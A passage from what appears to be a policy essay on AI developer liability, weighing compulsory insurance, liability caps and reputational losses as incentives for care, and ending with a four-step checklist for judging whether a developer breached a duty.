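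The insurer also has to know what the developer has done. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that required insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. An insurer could check for an approval step in an afternoon but would struggle to check how carefully a company had trained a model. If it charged careful and careless developers the same, neither would get a lower premium by taking care.

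*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes capping liability well above what the developer could pay itself and making insurance compulsory. The argument for a cap is that premiums would otherwise be prohibitive. Case one suggests how high the cap would need to be, but insurers may not offer that much coverage. OpenAI reportedly obtained $300 million in coverage, which is less than 4% of $8 billion. A regulator would avoid this problem by requiring the approval step directly, as long as it knew which safeguard to require.

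An accident also costs a developer more than damages. With the $500 million cap, the incentive returns if the accident would cost the developer another $7.5 billion in lost customers and market value. For a company worth $500 billion, that is a fall of 1.5%, which seems quite likely after a disaster in 1,000 hospitals. A small developer, or one whose part in the accident might never come out, has much less to fear.

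### Checklist

| Step | Write down | Signs that the judgment has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Duty | Who was hurt, which precaution was missing, what it cost and how much expected harm it would have prevented | Nobody can name the precaution; a small change in one estimate reverses the answer and nobody has checked |
| 2. Instrument | The document, its legal authority, its date and the feature or conduct it dictated | The evidence is a speech; the document is later than the conduct; a permission to use the model has become an instruction about how to build it |
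| 3. Defeat | The moral answer first, then each part of each defence, separately for each loss | One order excuses every loss; a legal shield has become proof that the developer did nothing wrong |
| 4. Enforcement | Who can act, what evidence they can use and how much the developer would really pay | A claim that failed for lack of evidence has become a finding of innocence; a winnable claim has become proof of deterrence, with no comparison between the expected payout and the cost of the precaution |
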